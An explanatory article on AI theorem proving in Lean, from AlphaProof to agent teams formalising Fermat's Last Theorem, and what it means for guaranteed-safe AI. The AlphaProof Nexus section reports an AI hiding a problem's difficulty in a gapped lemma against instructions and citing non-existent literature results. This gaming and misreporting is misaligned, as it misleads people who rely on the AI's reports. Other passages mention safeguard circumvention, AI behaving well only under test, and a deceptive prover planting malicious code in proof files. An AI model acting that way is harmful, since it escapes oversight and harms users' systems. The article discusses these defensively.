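# Progress in AI theorem proving as evidence on whether guaranteed-safe AI is feasible

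## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and where do formal proofs come in?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee that they are safe. In the strongest version, the guarantee is a proof that the system will stay within stated limits. The proof is about a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, so the guarantee depends on that model being accurate, and it covers only harms that someone has defined mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and grouped several existing research agendas under it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the seventeen people who wrote it. At that point, proofs of this kind took scarce experts a great deal of time. AI systems have since become good at finding them, which raises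 the question of how much closer guaranteed-safe AI has come.

Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI start from the limits of testing. Developers mostly judge an AI system by trying it out and by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Both methods can find failures, but they can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade once they had a theory of why bridges stand up.

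### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Every guaranteed-safe system has three components besides the AI itself, and an AI controller for a power grid illustrates what each does. The example comes from *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), written while Dalrymple was directing a programme on guaranteed-safe AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The controller would route power, decide when batteries charge and discharge, and react to faults in milliseconds. Testing would cover only the equipment failures and weather that engineers thought to simulate. The controller might handle all of these and still fail when a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts the output of solar panels.

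The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the grid, it would consist of equations that connect generation, demand, storage and the limits of the equipment. It only has to describe what bears on the safety question. Without a world model, engineers can restrict the controller's commands ("never send this signal"), but they can't prove that those restrictions produce the outcomes people care about, such as a hospital keeping its electricity. When a quantity such as demand can't be predicted exactly, the model can allow any value within a range, and a proof must then cover the whole range.

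The specification is a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. Dalrymple's two examples for the grid are that voltage never drops below a certain level and that a certain number of minutes of backup power is always available. Engineers can turn both into inequalities without much argument about what the words mean.

The verifier produces or checks evidence that the system meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 to be strong guarantees. Ordinary tests and automated searches for failures are in the lower half. At level 8, the evaluators know how much of the space of possible situations they have not yet covered. At level 9, they have an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct, relative to the world model. A formal proof is the case in which that limit is zero.

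They also give the definition in symbols. A policy π, which describes the AI system's external behavior, takes all past observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For the grid, ψ might be the probability that the voltage stays above its minimum for a year, with a permitted range from 0.9999 to 1.

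This definition applies however developers built the AI and whether or not anyone understands its inner workings, but the guarantee depends heavily on *m*. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for how an imperfect model weakens a proof: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering *n* steps will meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a controller that acts once a minute, with a one-in-a-million chance of model error each time, this lower bound is about 99.9 per cent over a day but only 59 per cent over a year. Operators would therefore keep comparing the real grid with the model after deployment, and would need a simpler backup controller ready to take over, since they can't just switch the grid off.

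### Statements and proofs

A formal proof is a proof in a form that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians rarely write this way, because a proof meant for people leaves out the tedious parts. A proof assistant is software in which people, or AI systems, write formal proofs and have them checked. Rocq and Isabelle are two of them. The one that matters most here is Lean, which is also a programming language and which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean's introductory textbook contains about the smallest theorem possible:

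```
theorem onePlusOneIsTwo : 1 + 1 = 2 :=
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement. The second line is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. Lean computes 1 + 1 and gets 2, so both sides are the same number. If someone changes the 2 to 15 and keeps the proof, Lean rejects the theorem with an error.

A theorem about a very simplified power grid is hardly longer. Suppose the controller always keeps at least 5 megawatts in reserve, and demand can rise by at most 5 megawatts before the controller acts again.

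```
theorem supplyHolds (reserve rise : Nat) (kept : 5 ≤ reserve)
    (bounded : rise ≤ 5) : rise ≤ reserve := Nat.le_trans bounded kept
```

`Nat` means that both quantities are whole numbers. The brackets list two assumptions: `kept` describes the controller's behaviour, and `bounded` is the world model. The specification, that the rise in demand never exceeds the reserve, comes after the last single colon. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which joins the two inequalities into one chain (the rise is at most 5, and 5 is at most the reserve). The proof covers every pair of numbers that fits the assumptions. There are infinitely many such pairs, so testing could never check them all. But if demand rises by 8 megawatts while the reserve is 6, `bounded` is false, and the grid fails even though the theorem is still true. According to the same textbook, theorem provers deal with purely mathematical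 statements, not with facts about the world, such as whether all birds can fly. Whether the grid will fail tonight is also a fact about the world, so Lean can handle it only once the world model expresses it mathematically.

Someone who uses a theorem can skip its proof, because any valid proof is as good as any other, but they need to read the statement and the definitions behind it carefully. If addition were defined to always return 0, for example, one could prove that 2 + 2 = 0. As theorems get harder, the proof usually grows much faster than the statement. Watkins (2025), in *Maths in a Minute*, works through a beginner's exercise in Lean, the expansion of (*a* + *b*)², in which the statement fits on one line and the proof takes eight commands. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. A schoolchild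 can read that claim, but the proof runs to hundreds of pages that few mathematicians could audit. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, concludes that people should check the question and let the machine check the answer, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

### A prover nobody has to trust

Finding a proof means searching through many possible steps, most of which lead nowhere useful. If a proof needs thirty steps and there are ten plausible options at each, there are 10^30 possible sequences, and a real proof can need thousands of steps with far more options at each. Mathematicians use insight to narrow the search, which is why their labour is expensive. No general algorithm can replace that insight, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof exists.

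Checking a finished proof takes no insight. The checker goes through the steps in order and tests whether each one follows a rule from a fixed list of logical rules. The thirty-step proof takes thirty such checks. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking one to confirming that the thing in your hand is a needle.

Proof assistants are designed to exploit this difference. In Lean, users mostly write proofs with tactics, which are programs that fill in routine steps and can be long, complex and full of bugs. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, then decides whether to accept the resulting proof. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proofs, so a faulty tactic can waste a user's time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. Specialists call this design the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician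 Nicolaas de Bruijn. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to writing a checker for Lean, quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's version, which says that one can believe a proof by relying on the kernel alone, ignoring possible bugs in the search. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), an essay by Lawrence Paulson, cites an earlier observation by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that even a proof of several megabytes needs only a small program to verify it. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura puts Lean's kernel at a few thousand lines of code, and other programmers have written independent versions as a cross-check.

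The same design works when an AI writes the proof. Language models make mistakes and state them with confidence, but their proofs can be useful without an expert's review because, as *Automation and Validation* (2025) explains, the proof assistant will reject incorrect ones. If the kernel is sound and people the users trust wrote the statement, a careless prover can only waste users' time. A prover that tries to deceive them calls for more precautions, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof, and malicious code could compromise the user's computer or change how Lean interprets the statement. For such cases, Lean's reference manual recommends writing the statement separately in a trusted environment, building the proof inside a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer), and then checking the exported proof outside the sandbox against the trusted statement.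 With those precautions, users don't have to trust the prover, but they do have to trust the sandbox and the checking tools.

A central worry about advanced AI is that people will have to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves, whose arguments may be persuasive but wrong and whose goals nobody can inspect. Using most kinds of work requires some trust in its source, but a formal proof can be checked without that trust, which is the main reason theorem proving bears on AI safety. A powerful AI that nobody trusts could design the grid controller and also write the proof that the controller meets its specification. In Dalrymple's scheme, a separate proof checker examines that proof before anyone connects the controller to the grid, so the powerful AI never interacts with the grid directly.

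As an extra layer of protection, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training the prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would have little information about the outside world and few ways to affect it. In practice, some provers have had broader training. De Moura describes proofs about a data-compression library written by Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving. Because such a prover has a lot of information about the world, safety depends more on the checker.

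The checker is only one part of what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof's guarantee to hold. For a theorem in pure mathematics, it includes the kernel, the definitions and the theorem's statement. For the grid, it also includes the world model and the assumption that the controller in the control room matches the one in the proof.

### What stood in the way

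Better provers would make guaranteed-safe AI much more feasible if the main obstacle is finding proofs. They would help less if the obstacle is writing specifications or modelling the world, because a prover can't start without a specification and a world model.

There is good evidence that proofs were an obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded in 2024 that even fairly simple guarantees about software took a lot of highly specialised labour. Engineers have had proof assistants for decades, and have used them to verify an operating system kernel and a C compiler. Yet according to *Prediction* (2025), by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, formal verification (proving that a system meets a specification) remained uncommon in industry, even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft. Kleppmann blames the work of writing the proofs, and de Moura also blames the cost. Both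 were writing about ordinary software, though, where the world model is often little more than a description of the permitted inputs.

For AI systems that deal with people, the other two components look much harder. *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, an essay by Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen, drew a comment from a reader who liked formal verification and had done doctoral research in a neighbouring field. The reader asked how anyone would build a model of human psychology that covers everything people might do, or write a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting that psychology. A faster prover would not help with either task. Using AI to write the specifications also has problems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into logic tends to produce formulas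 that are grammatically correct but wrong in meaning, and a proof built on such a formula gives false assurance.

So the answer probably differs from one system to the next. The grid is a favourable case because engineers already have equations for it and can state many of its safety limits as numbers, so the proof is a large share of the remaining work. A general-purpose assistant that advises millions of people is a much less favourable case, because a proof that it avoids harmful advice would need a formal definition of harmful advice, and nobody has one. How much a guarantee would add also depends on the difficulty world, which is an assumption about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Difficulty worlds range from easy, where ordinary training is enough, to hard, where training fails in ways that tests do not reveal.

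## How did AI reach olympiad level in formal mathematics?

In the summer of 2024, AI systems could prove very little in Lean that would challenge a good student. That July, Tsoukalas et al. (2024) released PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam, a hard North American competition for undergraduates, written as formal statements without proofs. They reported that the AI methods they tried had solved one of the 640 Lean problems. Eight days later, Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious contest for school students. By August 2026, an AI prover had solved every problem in PutnamBench. Most of the early gains came from training on proofs that Lean had checked, and many of the later ones came from better general-purpose language models.

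### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof is the Google DeepMind system that wrote the Lean proofs in 2024. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, a learning algorithm that had mastered chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when nothing remains. Lean checks that each move is valid and that the proof is complete.

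A Go program can practise endlessly by playing itself, but a prover needs statements to prove, and people had written few in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which is called autoformalisation. The translator started from about one million problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), and produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The total was so large because the translator produced many versions of each problem, varying in wording and logic, according to Boulay, Moulin and Chai's *Alphaproof and the IMO*.

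Some of those translations must have changed the problem's meaning. Such errors do much less harm in training than in a safety specification, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can practise on.

The network that suggests tactics has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The network takes the current goal as input and outputs some tactics to try and an estimate of how far the goal is from a finished proof. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

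Suppose the goal is to prove that 1 + 2 + … + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for every *n*. AlphaProof samples a handful of tactics and Lean runs them. Some fail with an error, and others produce new goals, which become branches of a search tree. AlphaProof then picks a promising branch, tries more tactics there, and uses the results to update its estimates for earlier points in the tree. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

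One of those tactics is induction, which replaces the goal with two new ones: the formula holds for 0, and if it holds for some *n* then it also holds for *n* + 1. The prover has to finish both goals, whereas a chess player needs only one good move in each position. AlphaProof represents such splits with a special kind of node in the tree. The node takes its score from the hardest goal below it, according to the summary in *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025) of a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaProof's developers. Otherwise the split could score well because the first goal was easy, even if the second was hopeless.

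AlphaProof learns by reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens the attempts that earn a reward. The reward depends on whether Lean accepts the proof. The steps of accepted proofs become training data, and the improved network can then solve harder problems. In half of its attempts during the main training run, AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement, which helped to weed out false translations. Hubert and colleagues allowed 250 search steps for a first attempt and 17 per cent more after each failure, up to 16,000. The training software rarely offered problems that the network had fully mastered, and it dropped those that the network had disproved.

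This kind of training requires a computer to check millions of attempts, using little compute and making almost no errors. Lean can do this for proofs. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a specification expresses what people want, so developers can't train an AI to write good specifications in the same way. This is a reason to expect the prover in a guaranteed-safe system to improve faster than the other parts.

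AlphaProof's proofs reflect training that rewarded correctness but not clarity. It proved an inequality from IMO 2020 in only two steps, applying a standard result about weighted averages and then passing the remaining algebra to one of Lean's automatic tactics, with a few cubes as hints. Its longer proofs are very hard to read, with stray brackets and variables called `and`, but Lean still accepts them.

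For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the attempt. A language model generates variants of the problem, and AlphaProof trains on these until it can solve the original. For a question about all whole numbers, for example, a variant might cover only even numbers or require only a weaker result. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning and describe using millions of variants. The table shows how extra computing improved AlphaProof's results on Lean versions of past IMO problems. The last two rows include training on variants. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

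| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computing for the bottom row as for the top one. The extra computing nearly doubled its success rate in number theory, but AlphaProof still failed on about four in five problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things).

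### The 2024 olympiad

The IMO has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate Google DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Its language model suggests points and lines to add to the diagram, and another program works out what follows from them. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

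Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions by the contest's rules. The four solved problems earned full marks and the other two earned none. Human contestants can earn a point for a useful partial argument, which would have been enough for gold.

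The systems had two advantages over the contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the result is no evidence that an AI could have done this correctly. The systems also had far more time. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems, according to Google DeepMind, though AlphaGeometry 2 needed only 19 seconds once it had the formal version of its problem. Still, Lean had checked AlphaProof's three proofs, and their difficulty surprised even Gowers, who had not thought a program could find such a non-obvious construction.

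### Writing whole proofs, and splitting them up

AlphaProof chooses one tactic at a time and needs a large search around each choice. Most of the prover models that followed in 2025 write a complete proof in one go. The model usually reasons about the statement in ordinary language, then produces a whole Lean file. If Lean rejects the file, the software can have the model start again or correct the file using the error message. Writing whole proofs makes the system much simpler to build and lets the model plan the argument before writing any of it. But Lean rejects a proof that contains even one mistake, so these models often make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem.

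The research group Numina and the Chinese company Moonshot AI showed with Kimina-Prover that this could work without a search tree. They used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason at length before committing to a proof. For Goedel-Prover-V2, a team led by Princeton researchers added training on artificial problems of increasing difficulty and taught the model to repair its proofs using Lean's error messages.

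A long proof is still hard to write without a mistake. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2025, deals with this by splitting the goal into subgoals. A large general-purpose model first writes a skeleton of the proof with gaps in it, and a smaller model with 7 billion parameters then fills each gap, as the slides for the course Harvard CS 2824 describe. In Lean, the word `sorry` marks a gap. A skeleton for a simple inequality could look like this:

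```
theorem twiceProduct (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have square : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have expand : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

The two lines that begin with `have` state intermediate facts, and the tactic `linarith` derives the conclusion from them. Lean can already confirm that the conclusion follows if both facts are true, and it warns that their proofs are missing. The small model then has to solve two easy problems instead of one harder one. It could fill the first gap using the fact that squares are never negative and the second using routine algebra. DeepSeek then used the completed proofs and the large model's reasoning to train a single model that could do both jobs. The course slides include a proof of about 280 lines for a problem from IMO 1992, much longer than earlier provers of this type could usually produce.

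Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, goes further by making lemmas the main unit of work. A lemma is a smaller theorem that helps to prove a bigger one. Seed-Prover states its lemmas separately and keeps the ones Lean has accepted, so that later attempts can reuse and combine them. Work on a gap in a skeleton, by contrast, may be lost if the plan is bad, because the gap belongs to one particular proof. On the hardest problems, Seed-Prover also generates thousands of conjectures about the problem, tries to prove or disprove each one, and adds the successes to its collection of lemmas.

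Aristotle, built by the start-up Harmonic, also works with lemmas, but it starts from an informal proof. A language model drafts this proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas and translates them into Lean. A search similar to AlphaProof's then tries to prove the lemmas. If it fails on some of them, the language model revises its plan based on what Lean has accepted so far.

All of these methods rely on the fact that once Lean has accepted a lemma, nobody needs to check it again when it is used in a larger proof. Unreliable models can therefore build a reliable proof from thousands of attempts. This property of formal proofs would also matter for guaranteed-safe AI.

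### miniF2F and PutnamBench

Researchers have mostly measured this progress with two sets of problems. miniF2F has 488 statements, ranging from school exercises to a few olympiad problems, and half of them are reserved for testing. PutnamBench is harder because it covers undergraduate subjects such as analysis and linear algebra, and its maintainers have expanded it from 640 Lean problems to 672. In both, the prover gets a formal statement, and a problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts the proof, so no human has to mark it.

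The table gives scores from around the time of each system's release. The PutnamBench scores for the systems from Kimina-Prover to Hilbert come from Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, a page that tracks benchmark results. The scores are only roughly comparable because some systems made many more attempts than others.

| System | Date | miniF2F (test half) | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
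| Best method at PutnamBench's launch | July 2024 | – | 1 of 640 |
| Kimina-Prover | April 2025 | 80.7% | 10 (smaller version) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% | 47 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 99.6% | 331 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 90.4% | 86 |
| Hilbert | September 2025 | 99.2% | 462 |
| Aleph Prover | December 2025 | – | 637 of 672 |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | – | 672 of 672 |

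miniF2F stopped being useful for comparing the best systems in 2025, and PutnamBench followed within about a year. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that its system solved the complete set with an average of about six hours and $74 per problem, using around 18 lemmas per proof. It had already reached 668 in January, so the last four problems took until August.

A strong general-purpose model can contribute a lot to formal theorem proving. Hilbert uses one to plan a proof and break it into pieces, and a specialised prover to help with the pieces. It solved 462 problems with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, but only 88 with gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open model from OpenAI.

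The PutnamBench problems go back to the 1960s, and books and websites contain solutions to them in ordinary language. A model may have been trained on those solutions and only translated them into formal proofs. That would still be useful, but the score would be weaker evidence that a prover can solve new problems. The Putnam exam of December 2025 was a better test because its problems were new. According to Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), a proctor gave the start-up the problems as each part of the exam began. Its system, AxiomProver, solved eight of the twelve in Lean before the exam ended and the other four over the following days. One proof took 165 minutes to find and ran to 1,333 lines with 78 theorems, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. So the provers can also solve new problems, at least of the kind set in exams.

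A newer benchmark, the Lean AI formalization leaderboard, contains harder theorems, most of which have a published informal proof. AxiomProver led it with 264 theorems solved.

### Proofs in Lean and proofs in English

At the 2025 IMO, some AI systems wrote their proofs in Lean. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that Harmonic published formal proofs for five of the six problems and ByteDance solved four, though people had to rewrite the questions in a form the systems could use.

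The best-known results that year were in ordinary language. Google DeepMind (2025) entered a version of Gemini that read the original questions and wrote its answers in English. IMO markers gave it 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35, under the students' time limits and without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked its answers, according to Scientific American. OpenAI had turned down an invitation to a Lean version of the contest. Its researcher Noam Brown explained, in a post quoted on Willison's weblog, that OpenAI was working on general reasoning without the constraints of Lean.

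In 2026, AI systems achieved perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported on a language model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, and The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* covered a second perfect score, by Huawei. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), RedNote banned human help during the test and sent its model's solutions to the IMO organisers for marking. The same article says that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the questions to four other AI systems and reported that each scored the full 42 points.

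| Year | Checked in Lean | Marked by people |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof: 3 of 6 problems | – |
| 2025 | Harmonic: 5 of 6; ByteDance: 4 of 6 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI: 35 of 42 points |
| 2026 | – | RedNote: 42 of 42 points |

AlphaGeometry 2's solution is missing from the 2024 row because its own geometry program, not Lean, derived the proof.

A perfect mark from IMO judges is good evidence that the solutions are right. The judges are experts, they already know how to solve the problems, and each solution is short enough to read carefully. But no computer has checked the steps, because a proof in English, unlike one in Lean, leaves some of them out. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes two main lines of AI research in mathematics: formal proving, which relies on a compiler, and informal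 proving, which relies on human experts.

The difference matters more as proofs get longer, because no panel of experts could read a 10,000-page safety argument as carefully as IMO judges read six short answers. An AI that wrote such an argument could still be very useful if it could also translate the argument into Lean. Skill at writing proofs in ordinary language is therefore evidence for the feasibility of guaranteed-safe AI only to the extent that it helps produce formal proofs.

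### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaProof, relies mainly on a general-purpose language model. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used it on unsolved research problems.

The user supplies a Lean file containing the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and marks which parts the system may change. In the simplest version, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file and Lean checks it after each turn. If the check fails, Gemini uses the error message to try again. If gaps remain at the end of a session, it adds a note summarizing its findings, and the next session starts from there. Several copies can work on the same problem without communicating.

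The full version can also send individual gaps to the original AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Its other addition is a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Lean can't rank these because it only distinguishes finished proofs from unfinished ones, so a cheaper language model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and gives them ratings like those of chess players. New attempts build mainly on the highest-rated proofs.

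One problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős helped to pose, shows how the parts work together. It concerns the sums made by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) to a number that uses only those digits in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question was whether these sums always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to *N*, however large *N* gets. Gemini guessed that they don't and wrote a proof plan with several gaps. AlphaProof filled all but one. Gemini judged the remaining step too big and broke it into three lemmas based on places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, which AlphaProof then proved.

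Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on 353 open problems from the Erdős collection. It solved nine, including two open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. Experts then checked that the nine Lean statements matched the original questions, which they had not always done at first. The system also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

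The team then tested simpler versions on the same nine problems, and the simplest one also solved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but about twice as expensive on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof by itself nor the simplest version with smaller Gemini models solved any. This suggests that a strong general-purpose model with access to Lean had become more important than a specially trained prover. However, the test covered only problems that the full version had already solved, so it can't show how the simplest version would have done on all 353.

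When the system couldn't solve a problem, it often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the original question, and left a gap there, even when instructed not to. In other cases it marked a gap as a known result from the literature when no such result existed. A tired reader might miss either kind of gap in an English proof, but the gaps remained visible in Lean, so the system could not count the problems as solved.

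Most of the successes were in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Mathlib already has the necessary definitions and problems often break into manageable pieces. The optimisation result is the closest to what guaranteed-safe AI needs. The researchers left the step sizes of an algorithm blank, and the system found new step sizes and a proof that the algorithm would then converge faster than earlier work had shown. Similarly, a grid engineer would want controller settings and a proof that they keep the voltage within its limits.

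## What can AI agents prove formally now?

In the autumn of 2026, AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and the longest proof in mathematics, and then helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. General-purpose models, often working in teams, did most of this work, rather than prover models trained specially for Lean. An agent is a language model that can run programs, edit files and keep working for hours without a person prompting each step. Like the simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, it writes proofs by editing a Lean file and correcting whatever Lean rejects.

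### From prover models to teams of agents

Taylor (2026) recalls in *Lean for the working mathematician* that in February 2026, getting a general-purpose model to formalise a research paper was far from trivial and the resulting code was extremely poor. Even so, Taylor and a colleague had two of their papers in Lean within a month. By November, Taylor was offering instructions to any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model. Taylor had learned Lean from about ten hours of classes and was probably the weakest student in them. One collaborator had no experience of Lean before March and has since produced several million lines of it.

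Larger jobs need many agents at once. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 30,000 agent runs formalised a 500-page combinatorics textbook in about a week. At that scale, agents slow each other down. When one agent changes a proof in a Lean project, Lean has to recheck every file that depends on the changed file, even if the theorem's statement is the same. A person or a supervising agent also has to merge the changes one at a time, which becomes the bottleneck when there are thousands of agents.

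### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. A reviewer found a gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor. The version he published in 1995 runs to 129 pages and relies on a great deal of earlier work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project, funded for five years, to formalise the theorem in Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had completed a Lean formalisation in 11 days.

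The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Dozens of agents proved 30,300 theorems, or nearly two a minute, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. The agents ran on a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and produced about six billion tokens. The proof is so long partly because a Lean proof can't skip steps, and partly because Mathlib contained only some of the mathematics that Wiles relied on. The agents had to formalize the rest, in algebra, geometry, harmonic analysis and number theory.

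Claude's first attempts failed. The agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts produced only about 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, an open platform for formalising mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, had designed the platform with colleagues at Columbia University.

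Prove2Me keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof. Nobody can edit a statement after it is submitted, but any agent can submit a proof of it. A proof can rely on theorems that haven't been proved yet, much as DeepSeek's skeletons had gaps to fill later. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch.

Their running example is the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. A cube in *n* dimensions has 2^*n* corners. If someone chooses more than half of them, then at least one chosen corner has √*n* or more chosen neighbours. In four dimensions, for instance, any choice of 9 of the 16 corners includes a corner with at least two chosen neighbours. The proof-sketch derives this from three main lemmas about matrices, which are tables of numbers, and their eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space:

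- A certain matrix for the whole cube has √*n* as half of its eigenvalues and −√*n* as the other half.
- Deleting fewer than half of the rows, and the matching columns, leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is still at least √*n*.
- Some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbours as that largest eigenvalue.

Each lemma becomes a separate task. An agent can prove a lemma without downloading the main theorem, and the platform marks the main theorem as proved once all the lemmas have proofs.

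In the Fermat's Last Theorem project, a huge graph linked each theorem to the theorems it depended on. Agents used the graph to decide what to prove next, so they no longer had to remember the state of the whole project. Because statements and proofs were in separate files, Lean had much less to recheck when a proof changed. Each statement also had a plain-language description, which let agents search for theorems they could reuse.

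A false statement in such a graph can waste a lot of work, because other agents may build on it. Prove2Me therefore accepts disproofs as well as proofs. During work on the sensitivity conjecture, one agent wrote a proof sketch that relied on a false lemma, and a second agent disproved the lemma. The first agent then added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

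It is hard to tell how much of the success came from the platform. Six agents on Prove2Me produced 151,000 lines for a textbook on bandit algorithms, slightly more lines than the 30,000 runs produced for the combinatorics textbook. But the six agents used newer models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the models. The Fermat project wasn't a controlled experiment either, and Peng had a stake in the platform. Still, the platform fits the failure Anthropic described well, because the agents could already prove theorems but lacked a shared record of which ones to prove.

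Peng's only mathematical input during the project was occasional high-level instructions, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". People had contributed far more before the project began. Claude followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof, and Mathlib already contained the theorem's statement. A comparison tool confirmed that Claude had proved exactly that statement, and Lean accepted the proof with only its three standard axioms (the basic assumptions behind all its mathematics). Buzzard also compiled the code, on a much larger computer that he had to borrow.

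### The classification of finite simple groups

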